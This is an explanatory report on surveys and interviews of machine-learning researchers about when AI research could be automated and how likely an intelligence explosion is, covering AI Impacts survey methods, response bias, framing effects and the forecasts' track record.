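# What machine-learning researchers think about automating AI research and an intelligence explosion

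## The two questions and the researchers who were asked

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work that makes AI better: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round faster than the last, so that progress becomes many times faster within a few years. Since 2016, several groups have asked machine-learning researchers when they expect AI research to be automated and whether an intelligence explosion would follow. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the longest series of these surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the AI Impacts survey). Smaller interview studies followed in 2024 and 2025.

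AI research could be automated without causing an intelligence explosion, though people often conflate the two. Suppose a researcher spends one week writing the code for an experiment, which then runs for three weeks on the lab's chips. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the cycle would shrink from four weeks to three, and the lab could run a third more experiments, but no more than that until it bought more chips. Having the AI choose the experiments too would not shorten the three weeks. For an explosion, the AI would also have to find ways to learn more from the same computing power, by running experiments that need less of it or by choosing better ones, and keep finding them after the easy gains had run out.

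Researchers' own views of what drives progress give this limit some weight. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the previous decade. The median answer was that the field would have made 30% less progress. If the same relation held for increases in effort, which the survey didn't cover, ten times the effort would bring a little over three times the progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 2023 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Those respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and ranked less researcher effort among the least damaging changes. However, the answers for the different inputs were fairly close together, and surprisingly many people answered 0%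 or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

### From Good's machine to a survey question

The mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, in an essay called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity would design better machines than people could, and those machines would design still better ones. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention that humans need ever make. People remember the essay for this line, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats it.

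Half a century later, in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts to put a probability on the idea. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote to 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They got 170 replies. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that within two years of it, and within thirty, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

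The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty years. On the thirty-year question, the median was 90% among participants in the general-intelligence conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors. The conference participants also replied at a much higher rate, 65% against 29%, so the overall figure leans towards their view.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked a very similar question, in which respondents assume HLMI and give the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) states that its definition of HLMI is based on Müller and Bostrom's, and AI Impacts describes its question on the date of HLMI as much like theirs. The wording strongly suggests that AI Impacts also took the "vastly better" question from them, since the assumption and the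 two intervals are the same. In both questionnaires, the next question asks whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity and offers the same five steps from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows.

The changes matter when comparing the answers. AI Impacts asks about all professions, while Müller and Bostrom asked about most, and it also counts machines that are vastly cheaper than people but not vastly more capable. Neither version mentions AI improving AI, so a respondent could expect vastly better machines for some other reason, such as a large increase in funding. AI Impacts therefore has a separate question about that feedback loop, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and within five years technological progress becomes more than ten times faster.

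The survey's definition of HLMI is also more demanding. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A second term, "full automation of labor", applies to occupations. It is reached when every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that somebody could build machines to do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, a world with HLMI ought to have full automation of labor already, yet respondents expect full automation decades later than HLMI.

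The question about automating AI research is in the survey's section on occupations. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asks when four specific ones will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts writes individually to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. At first the venues were the conferences NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

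| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June 2016 | All 2015 NIPS and ICML authors it could contact (1,634) | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |

Surveying researchers from more venues in 2023 seems to have made little difference to the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025) found that respondents from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the whole sample.

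Respondents in 2016 were paid. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a test of whether payment raised the response rate. AI Impacts offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 authors and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

AI Impacts puts most questions to only a random subset of respondents, to keep the questionnaire to about 15 minutes. The total of 2,778 respondents is therefore misleading as a sample size for any one result. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on HLMI, 774 answered the one on full automation of labor, and 299, 298 and 282 answered the three on an intelligence explosion. Because the subsets were random, they still represent all the respondents, but less precisely. With 299 answers, a share near one half has a margin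 of error of about six percentage points.

Respondents are also randomly given one of two versions of the questions about dates. Half name the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of a milestone. The other half give the chance of the milestone arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI, because of a mistake in 2016 that AI Impacts has kept for consistency). Someone with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both versions. A difference between the two groups' answers is a framing effect, which comes from the wording of a question rather than its content.

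To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs of year and probability. The curve gives that person's probability for every year. AI Impacts then averages all the curves to get the aggregate forecast, and the survey's 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. That date may differ from the one the median respondent would give. In 2023, for example, AI Impacts treated an answer of "never" as a date 100 million years away, which lowered the average for every relevant year.

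### Who did not answer

About five in six of the people AI Impacts contacts do not reply, and their views may differ from those of the people who do. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's earlier questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. If doubters generally do the same, the answers will overstate what the field expects. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply and got three more responses, too few to show whether non-respondents think differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also says that expert surveys in general may overrepresent optimists about the field's potential.

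Katja Grace, who leads the survey, collected the replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025. The invitation is deliberately vague. It gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk, so most people should not know what they are accepting or refusing. It includes the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could work out the rest. But people who dislike the questions would presumably also quit on seeing them, and 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. Grace also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a response rate of about 10% for a mailing list as long as the one used in 2023.

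That reply is fairly convincing for people who quit partway through the survey, but less so for the roughly 15% who opened it in 2023 and left without answering any questions. Respondents most often skipped a version of the question about when the job of AI researcher would be fully automatable, but 90% of those who saw it answered.

When AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the timing of HLMI, only 7.6% chose "a great deal", and 10.3% chose it for the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues conclude that people with an ideological stake in the subject cannot be a large part of the sample, which seems right. Less reassuringly, the figures also mean that most answers come from people without a special interest in the question. In the 2016 survey, a third of respondents had thought about the timing of HLMI only "a little" or "very little".

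Grace also reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of AI gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something comparably bad, the same as respondents overall. This suggests that enthusiasts did not skew the survey's most quoted number. It would be good to see the same split for the answers on AI research and an intelligence explosion, where enthusiasts' influence might be quite different.

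To see who was missing from the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author. Respondents to the 2016 survey also had fewer citations than non-respondents, averaging about 2,700 compared with about 4,500, a difference that Grace and colleagues call small.

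Their defence is that most of these traits made no statistically significant difference to what people said about the date of HLMI or its consequences. But researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and were somewhat less likely to respond, so a perfectly balanced sample would give earlier dates, not later ones as the usual complaint implies.

This is reassuring for HLMI, as far as a check on a few hundred people can be, but it does not necessarily apply to the automation of AI research. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), are the first to see how AI performs on their own work, so a shortage of industry respondents probably matters more on that question than on most others. Lab employees who no longer publish are never invited, so comparing respondents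 with non-respondents cannot reveal their absence.

The last complaint is that the surveys were funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority, along with other funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes directly to respondents to reduce bias. A stronger answer is that Grace and colleagues registered their 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so a sceptic can redo the calculations without relying on an argument about motives. A funder could still influence which questions get asked, but those have stayed nearly the same since 2016.

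### The missing survey and the interviews

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. On 30 July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon. Three months later, the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon", and in early January 2026 the FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog. The results still appear to be unpublished. The latest available answers in the series therefore date from October 2023, before AI agents could do much of a researcher's programming.

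Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, interviewed researchers in 2024 about how much of their work AI could take over. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 interviews from 2025 about how AI research might become automated and what might follow.

So few interviewees cannot show how common an opinion is. If 15 of 25 held some view, the true share in the field could be anything from about 40% to nearly 80%, even if they were a random sample, which interviewees seldom are. Measuring shares, and how they change from year to year, requires a large survey with fixed wording. But a questionnaire records a number without the reasoning behind it, and nobody can ask respondents what they took "AI researcher" to mean. Grace and colleagues admit that they do not know why respondents expect full automation of labor to come more than sixty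 years after HLMI. Interviews with a few of those respondents might explain more than another two thousand questionnaires.

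## When and how far researchers expect AI research to be automated

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a publishable machine-learning paper years before it could do the whole job of an AI researcher. The questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) gave them no description of that job. Its questions about tasks were much more specific, and a task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

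| What AI would have to do | 50% date in the 2023 aggregate forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Download and fine-tune an open-source language model, improving its score on a set benchmark | 2028 or earlier |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 |
| Carry out a study on a given research question and write a paper good enough for such a conference | 2042 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) | 2047 |
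| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 |
| Do the job of an AI researcher | Between 2050 and 2116 |
| Do every job (full automation of labor) | 2116 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of new data. In this task, the two tasks involving papers, and the mathematics problem, AI gets an initial instruction and must then work "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues plot the job of AI researcher as a point on a chart, later than the mathematics problem and earlier than full automation of labor.

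It makes sense for the researcher's whole job to be automated later than the paper-writing task, because a researcher also has to choose the question, which is already given in the task. Choosing it takes research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

The 2016 respondents thought automating the job of AI researcher was even further off. In their paper on that survey, Grace and colleagues report dates of 2096 for respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe, 2125 for Asia and about 2140 for North America. Their table of these dates seems to mix up the labels of the other three occupations, since it puts truck drivers decades later than the paper's abstract does, but the figures in the AI researcher row could not belong to any of those occupations. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave earlier dates for AI researchers than the 2016 respondents did, but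 later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople.

Forecasts of when the job of AI researcher could be fully automated became much earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues compared the average answers of respondents who named a year for a 50% chance, excluding the most extreme answers. The average expected time until full automation was possible was about 22 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval of 9 to 35 years. The time that passed between the surveys accounts for only about one of those years. The expected time fell by six years for surgeons and hardly changed for truck drivers. The comparison covers only one of the two versions of the question, so the aggregate date need not have moved by 22 years.

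Opinions that moved by two decades in fourteen months were probably not very firm. Forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that included people who had also answered in 2016. The year by which that group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 in the first survey to 2076 in the second.

### Why the job comes later than every task

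HLMI includes every task of an AI researcher, so if it arrives in 2047, machines will be able to do AI research by then. Yet respondents expect the job of AI researcher to be automated after 2050, and the last of all jobs in 2116. AI Impacts pointed out the same problem in the 2016 answers, which put HLMI before even the automation of AI researchers. Respondents also expect the unsolved mathematics problem to be solved later than HLMI, but that isn't strictly a contradiction, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still be unable to solve a problem that none of them has solved.

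AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about occupations, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. Respondents are assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views, and the gap of about 70 years between their answers almost certainly comes from the questions.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of this gap. Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. That might explain a late date for surgeons, but it fits AI researchers less well because they work mostly on computers. Only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for wars or other disasters, though they would have to think these very likely for this to explain a gap of decades. Some respondents may also have ignored the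 instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace people.

The remaining suggestion, that thinking through particular occupations changes people's expectations, seems the most plausible one in the case of AI research. Respondents can answer a question about "every task" from a general impression of AI, but when asked about their own job they are likely to think of its difficult parts. AI Impacts also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77.

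A third method gives a date close to the 2047 forecast for HLMI. AI Impacts asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. Most respondents said progress in their area had sped up, which would make the date earlier. However, an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before AI could do every task, so this is weak support for the 2047 forecast.

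### What the wording and the averaging do to the dates

Answers also depend on how the date question is asked. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away among respondents asked to name the year, and 34 years away among those asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

The 2016 answers differ even more for the job of AI researcher. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of the job being automated gave a median answer of 50 years, while those asked for the chance within 50 years gave a median of 10%. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which version is more accurate. The difference may arise because asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will, which may encourage people to choose a year within a span they can imagine.

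The percentages cause a further problem for distant milestones. The longest interval for jobs is 50 years, so half of the 2023 respondents gave no estimate for any year after 2073. Their median chance of full automation of labor by then was 10%, so their contribution to the 2116 date comes from extending the curves fitted to their answers. The 2016 survey's dates for AI researchers have the same weakness because its percentages stopped at 2066.

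Averaging the curves also gives a lot of weight to extreme views. Suppose three respondents put the chance of reaching a milestone by some year at 2%, 10% and 90%. The average is 34%, although two of the three put it at 10% or less. For later years, a few very low answers hold the average down instead.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) examined how much these choices matter. For full automation of labor, he found that the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. An average of 50% around 2116 therefore mostly reflects disagreement among respondents, few of whom seem to have thought the odds were even for that year.

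His own analysis takes the median probability for each year, so a few extreme answers matter less. He also pools the answers on HLMI and full automation of labor, giving each question equal weight, because he regards them as two wordings of the same question. The pooled forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. With the original method, the separate forecasts reach 80% in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for full automation of labor.

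Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with curves that match all three of a person's answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match all three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the curves hardly changed the aggregate forecast, so the poor fit matters much less than the choice between mean and median.

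Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and moderate confidence in pooling. His main reason for pooling is practical. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the one for HLMI. That is a good reason to stop quoting the HLMI date of 2047 alone, but the pooled date of 2073 isn't obviously a better forecast, because it is a compromise between two groups whose disagreement nobody has explained. His plots of the range of opinion are more informative. They show that for 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%.

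### Eight researchers describe their work

The survey answers do not show how much of an AI researcher's job AI might take over before it can do all of it. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities open-ended questions about this. Owen did the study for Epoch AI, with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute.

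The interviewees described research as a cycle. They decide which problem is important, form a hypothesis about how to make progress on it, design an experiment, write the code, run it and use the results to choose what to do next. Six emphasised planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that these take relatively little time. All eight said that engineering, mostly coding and debugging, was essential and slow. It remained a core part of their work even as they became more senior and took on more planning and management.

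The researchers' examples help explain why it is slow. One researcher had spent at least a month writing different versions of sparse attention, a technique that saves computation by having a language model relate each word to only some of the others. Some errors are hard to reproduce or appear only now and then. In other cases the program runs but gives mathematically wrong results, so the researcher has no error message to start from.

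The eight disagreed about how much of this work AI would take over in the next five years, that is, by the summer of 2029:

- Two were pessimistic. They expected better coding assistants with a modest effect on research, and one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.
- Four expected assistants to become more and more helpful, especially with coding, but to automate few tasks completely.
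- Two were very optimistic. They expected researchers to describe an experiment in ordinary language and have AI agents write the code and run it. Judging by how they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work.

Most of the eight researchers stressed that they had little confidence in these predictions. They agreed much more about where automation would come from. All eight focused on engineering, and they disagreed mainly about when AI would be good enough at it.

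Owen groups the obstacles that interviewees named under five headings. The first is reliability. If an agent tests a method from a paper and reports failure, the researcher cannot tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. The second is open-ended planning, which means working out how to carry out an instruction such as raising a model's score from 75% to 80%. The third is long-context reasoning, because a model that can take in a whole code repository may still use it poorly. The fourth is depth of reasoning. One interviewee thought GPT-4's reasoning was too shallow to design software that suits both the researcher and the chips. The fifth is novelty, which matters most for the largest models, because some new training methods work only at that scale and AI has no earlier example to copy.

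Some interviewees saw obstacles that better models might not remove. Researchers may need to know their code in detail, and they would lose that knowledge if they handed the coding to AI. Agents that run their own experiments would also use a lot of computing power.

Owen also showed the interviewees sample tasks from tests then under development. In one, an AI system must add sparse attention to an existing model, fine-tune it and measure its performance. In another, it must fix a timing error in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight thought AI able to do such tasks by itself would automate a significant part of their work, perhaps half of their hours. One put it at 60%. The other two said their work depended on harder, more open-ended problems, and one estimated that the sparse-attention task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

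Six of the eight also doubted that AI would reach this level in the near future, so they expected the tests to matter a great deal, but not soon. Five would have preferred tests of partial automation, in which AI helps a researcher instead of replacing them for a whole task.

### How the forecasts have fared

The survey's earliest research milestone, fine-tuning a language model, was forecast for 2028 but seems to have been reached already. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) places fine-tuning a small model at the easy end of what AI can do in research, and coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success, at the hard end.

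METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. The *AI 2027* scenario extrapolated the trend in time horizons to forecast when AI would become superhuman at coding, a step towards automating AI research.

Epoch AI objects that the tests used to measure the time horizon leave out many of the tasks and complexities of research. A longer time horizon would therefore not show whether AI had become good at the open-ended planning that Owen's interviewees described. The interviewees' five-year predictions also have more than two and a half years left.

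Epoch AI compiled a list of over sixty tasks at frontier labs to cover the work that such tests miss, grouped into six categories that follow the research cycle. The list is modeled on a database of American occupations that economists use to track automation, but the database's descriptions are far too broad for this purpose. Epoch AI's tasks are more specific, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge.

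Its staff rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the directing. At 3, it does large parts under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request. At 5, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The two optimists of 2024 in effect predicted that coding and running experiments would reach a 4 by 2029, while the four in the middle predicted a 2 or a 3.

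Repeating these ratings over time would test such predictions better than tracking the length of coding tasks. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI admits. An average over all sixty tasks could also mislead, because automating most of them would matter less if the remaining tasks delayed everything else. Some tasks may also disappear, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos, for example.

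## How likely researchers think an intelligence explosion is

Researchers' median answers about an intelligence explosion range from 10% to 80%, depending on exactly what AI Impacts asks. Its survey has three questions on the subject, and in 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent at most one.

- In the argument question, respondents read a claim that some people have made: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, AI progress included. The claim is that such a loop could, in under five years, make technology advance "more than an order of magnitude faster", meaning more than ten times faster. Respondents choose how likely they find the argument "to be broadly correct".
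- In the speed-up question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist. They give the chance that global technological improvement will then "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence, within two years of HLMI and within thirty.
- In the superiority question, they again assume HLMI, and give the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the same two periods. Vastly cheaper machines count too.

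| Median answer (number of respondents) | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Tenfold speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Tenfold speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
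| Vastly better machines within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Only one median changed in seven years. The forecast date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so ChatGPT's release seems to have changed researchers' minds about when HLMI will come but not about what would follow it.

The thirty-year figures do not show that respondents expect an explosion, because progress can become ten times faster over thirty years if its speed doubles about every nine years. The speed would have to double every eighteen months for a tenfold increase in five years, and about every seven months for one in two years. Only these shorter periods fit the idea of an explosion. Based on the two-year answers, Grace and colleagues called explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable" in their paper on the 2016 survey. Those answers varied widely, with the middle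 half of respondents giving probabilities from 5% to 50% for a dramatic speed-up and from 1% to 25% for vastly better machines.

Respondents also consider a tenfold speed-up in technological progress more likely than machines vastly better than people. This makes sense because machines only slightly better than people could greatly speed up progress if there were enough of them.

### What "about even" means

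The argument question has five possible answers, each covering a range of probabilities. The figures for 2016 and 2022 come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
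| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

Of the 299 respondents in 2023, 23% chose "quite unlikely" and 24% chose "unlikely", for a total of 47%. The median answer was therefore narrowly "about even". If the answers in that group were evenly spread, the median probability would be about 43%. The median would have fallen to "unlikely" if another three or four in every hundred respondents had chosen that answer instead, a shift well within the margin of error.

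29% of respondents leaned towards the argument and 47% leaned against it. Taking the middle of each band (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) gives a mean of about 44%. The bands are wide, so the true mean could be anywhere from 34% to 54%. The same calculation gives 43% for 2016 and 45% for 2022.

Different people answered the speed-up question, so it provides a rough check on the 44% figure. A smooth curve through its medians, 20% at two years and 80% at thirty, gives about 35–40% at five years, depending on its shape. That is a little lower, but close enough to suggest that the wording of the argument did not greatly inflate the answers.

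The chart of these answers in the journal version by Grace and colleagues appears to print the percentage bands in reverse, with "quite likely" as 0–20% and "quite unlikely" as 81–100%. A reader going by the percentages would conclude that 47% of respondents gave the argument better than 60% odds, when they actually gave it 40% or less. The caption also describes a speed-up within five years of HLMI, but the question does not mention HLMI. Its condition is that AI does nearly all research and development, which could happen earlier, because HLMI requires machines to do every other task as well. The caption correctly states that a majority chose "about even" or higher, but 71% of the 2023 respondents chose "about even" or lower.

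### Could AI do nearly all research and development?

The argument assumes this condition, so a respondent could accept the reasoning and still doubt that the condition will ever hold. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Researchers from frontier labs, academics, officials and forecasters discussed how far the automation of AI research could go. The report describes two ways automation might stop short.

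One possibility is that the parts of research AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain, a principle known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go ten times faster. The argument requires a larger speedup than that, so "nearly all" has to mean more than 90% of the time that research takes, including the time spent waiting for experiments. The other possibility is that each time AI takes over some tasks, further progress requires a new kind of contribution that only people can make.

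People who expect an explosion reply that faster progress would soon remove such obstacles. AI might at first make research only 20% more productive, they argue, but that would lead to better AI, which would take on harder tasks and raise the gain to tenfold and then a hundredfold. Whether the gains would grow this way depends on how similar the remaining tasks are to the automated ones. Sceptics think AI has so far taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. If they are right, quick progress on those tasks is weak evidence that the remaining ones will be automated quickly.

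One lab researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI already did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another had used it to produce about a thousand training environments for future models. Both examples are closer to engineering than to deciding what to study.

The wording is also a problem because the argument is about all research and development, and AI research is only a small part of that. Some workshop participants thought that AI able to do AI research would quickly master other fields. Others thought it would need large amounts of data from each field, and that many fields can only advance through physical trial and error. A respondent who expected AI itself to improve explosively, but medicine and manufacturing to lag behind, could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

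### Would more research effort speed up AI?

Answers to the survey's question about halving the inputs to the past decade's progress give sceptics some support here. Respondents imagine, for example, that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20.

| Input | Less progress (2016 median) | Less progress (2022 median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Falling cost of computing | 50% | 60% |
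| Work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 35% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Respondents in both 2016 and 2022 thought that halving the number of researchers would slow progress less than halving any other input they were asked about. If the same relation held for large increases, making progress ten times faster would take about 90 times as much effort based on the 2016 answers, and about 250 times as much based on the 2022 answers. These estimates extrapolate far beyond a question about halving, and only 71 people answered the part about researchers in 2016.

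Human researchers could not realistically supply these multiples, but AI perhaps could, because it can run in many copies. Respondents rated better algorithms, which are also a product of research, much more highly than effort. This suggests that they saw good ideas as scarcer than people to work on them, in which case AI that had good ideas would matter more than AI that only added labour.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, tested this reply in March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much intellectual labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run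 on additional chips. The interviewees then estimated how long a given amount of progress would take.

| Researcher | 3 years of normal progress | 10 years of normal progress | Other estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 years | 4–5 years | 30 years of progress in 10 |
| 2 | – | – | 5 years of progress in 18 months |
| 3 | – | – | 60 years of progress in 3 |
| 4 | About 4 months | 3–4 years | – |
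| 5 | 1 year | 1–2 years | – |

Forethought summarizes the researchers' forecasts as progress 2 to 20 times faster. Only the third researcher clearly went beyond tenfold. The fourth expected a tenfold speed-up at first, then a drop to two or three times the normal pace, with the next seven years' worth of progress taking about three years. The first and fifth expected the pace to rise over time, as an explosion requires, though the first expected an overall pace of only about three times normal.

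Most of the five said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power. The five disagreed widely about how far AI could get around this. Their estimates of the gain from eliminating all bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold, and their estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. One estimated that better allocation of people and chips would give a 5% gain, while another estimated a gain of tenfold to a hundredfold.

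Much of this disagreement is about how well small experiments can replace large ones. Small experiments need little compute, and most of the work is coding them, so AI could do far more of them. But some methods only work at scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Even so, most of them estimated tenfold or less, which is evidence for the sceptics' view. However, the scenario leaves out part of the feedback loop, because the copies never become more skilled than the people they replace and cannot speed up the supply of chips. Some interviewees thought that speeding up chip supply would be among the copies' first projects.

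### Would the speed-up pass tenfold within five years?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which produces tools and knowledge that scientists use to do more science. The number of researchers has grown exponentially and their computers have become vastly faster, yet in his judgement scientific progress has been roughly linear. He thought this was mainly because the remaining problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, and because a larger field is harder to coordinate.

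Suppose each improvement makes AI researchers twice as productive. The pace of progress then depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. If it is twice as hard, it takes just as long, and progress stays steady. If it is one and a half times as hard, it takes three quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If it is three times as hard, it takes one and a half times as long, and the loop fizzles out, another outcome that Toner and colleagues describe.

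Chollet's history suggests that research usually gets harder fast enough to offset growth in the number of researchers. But he estimates that this number doubled only every 15 to 20 years, while AI could multiply the research workforce hundreds of times within a few years. Rising difficulty might eventually offset that growth too, but progress could speed up tenfold first. His point about coordination is harder to judge. One of Forethought's interviewees agreed with it, and worried that AI copies would create work for each other, as engineers do when they review each other's code. Another thought that AI workers could avoid much of the miscommunication and conflicting interests that slow down human companies.

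METR published forecasts of a smaller speed-up in August 2025. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with outstanding records of predicting events in general, how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. This meant that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress by how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match a newer model. This measure, called effective compute, counts both growth in computing power and better algorithms.

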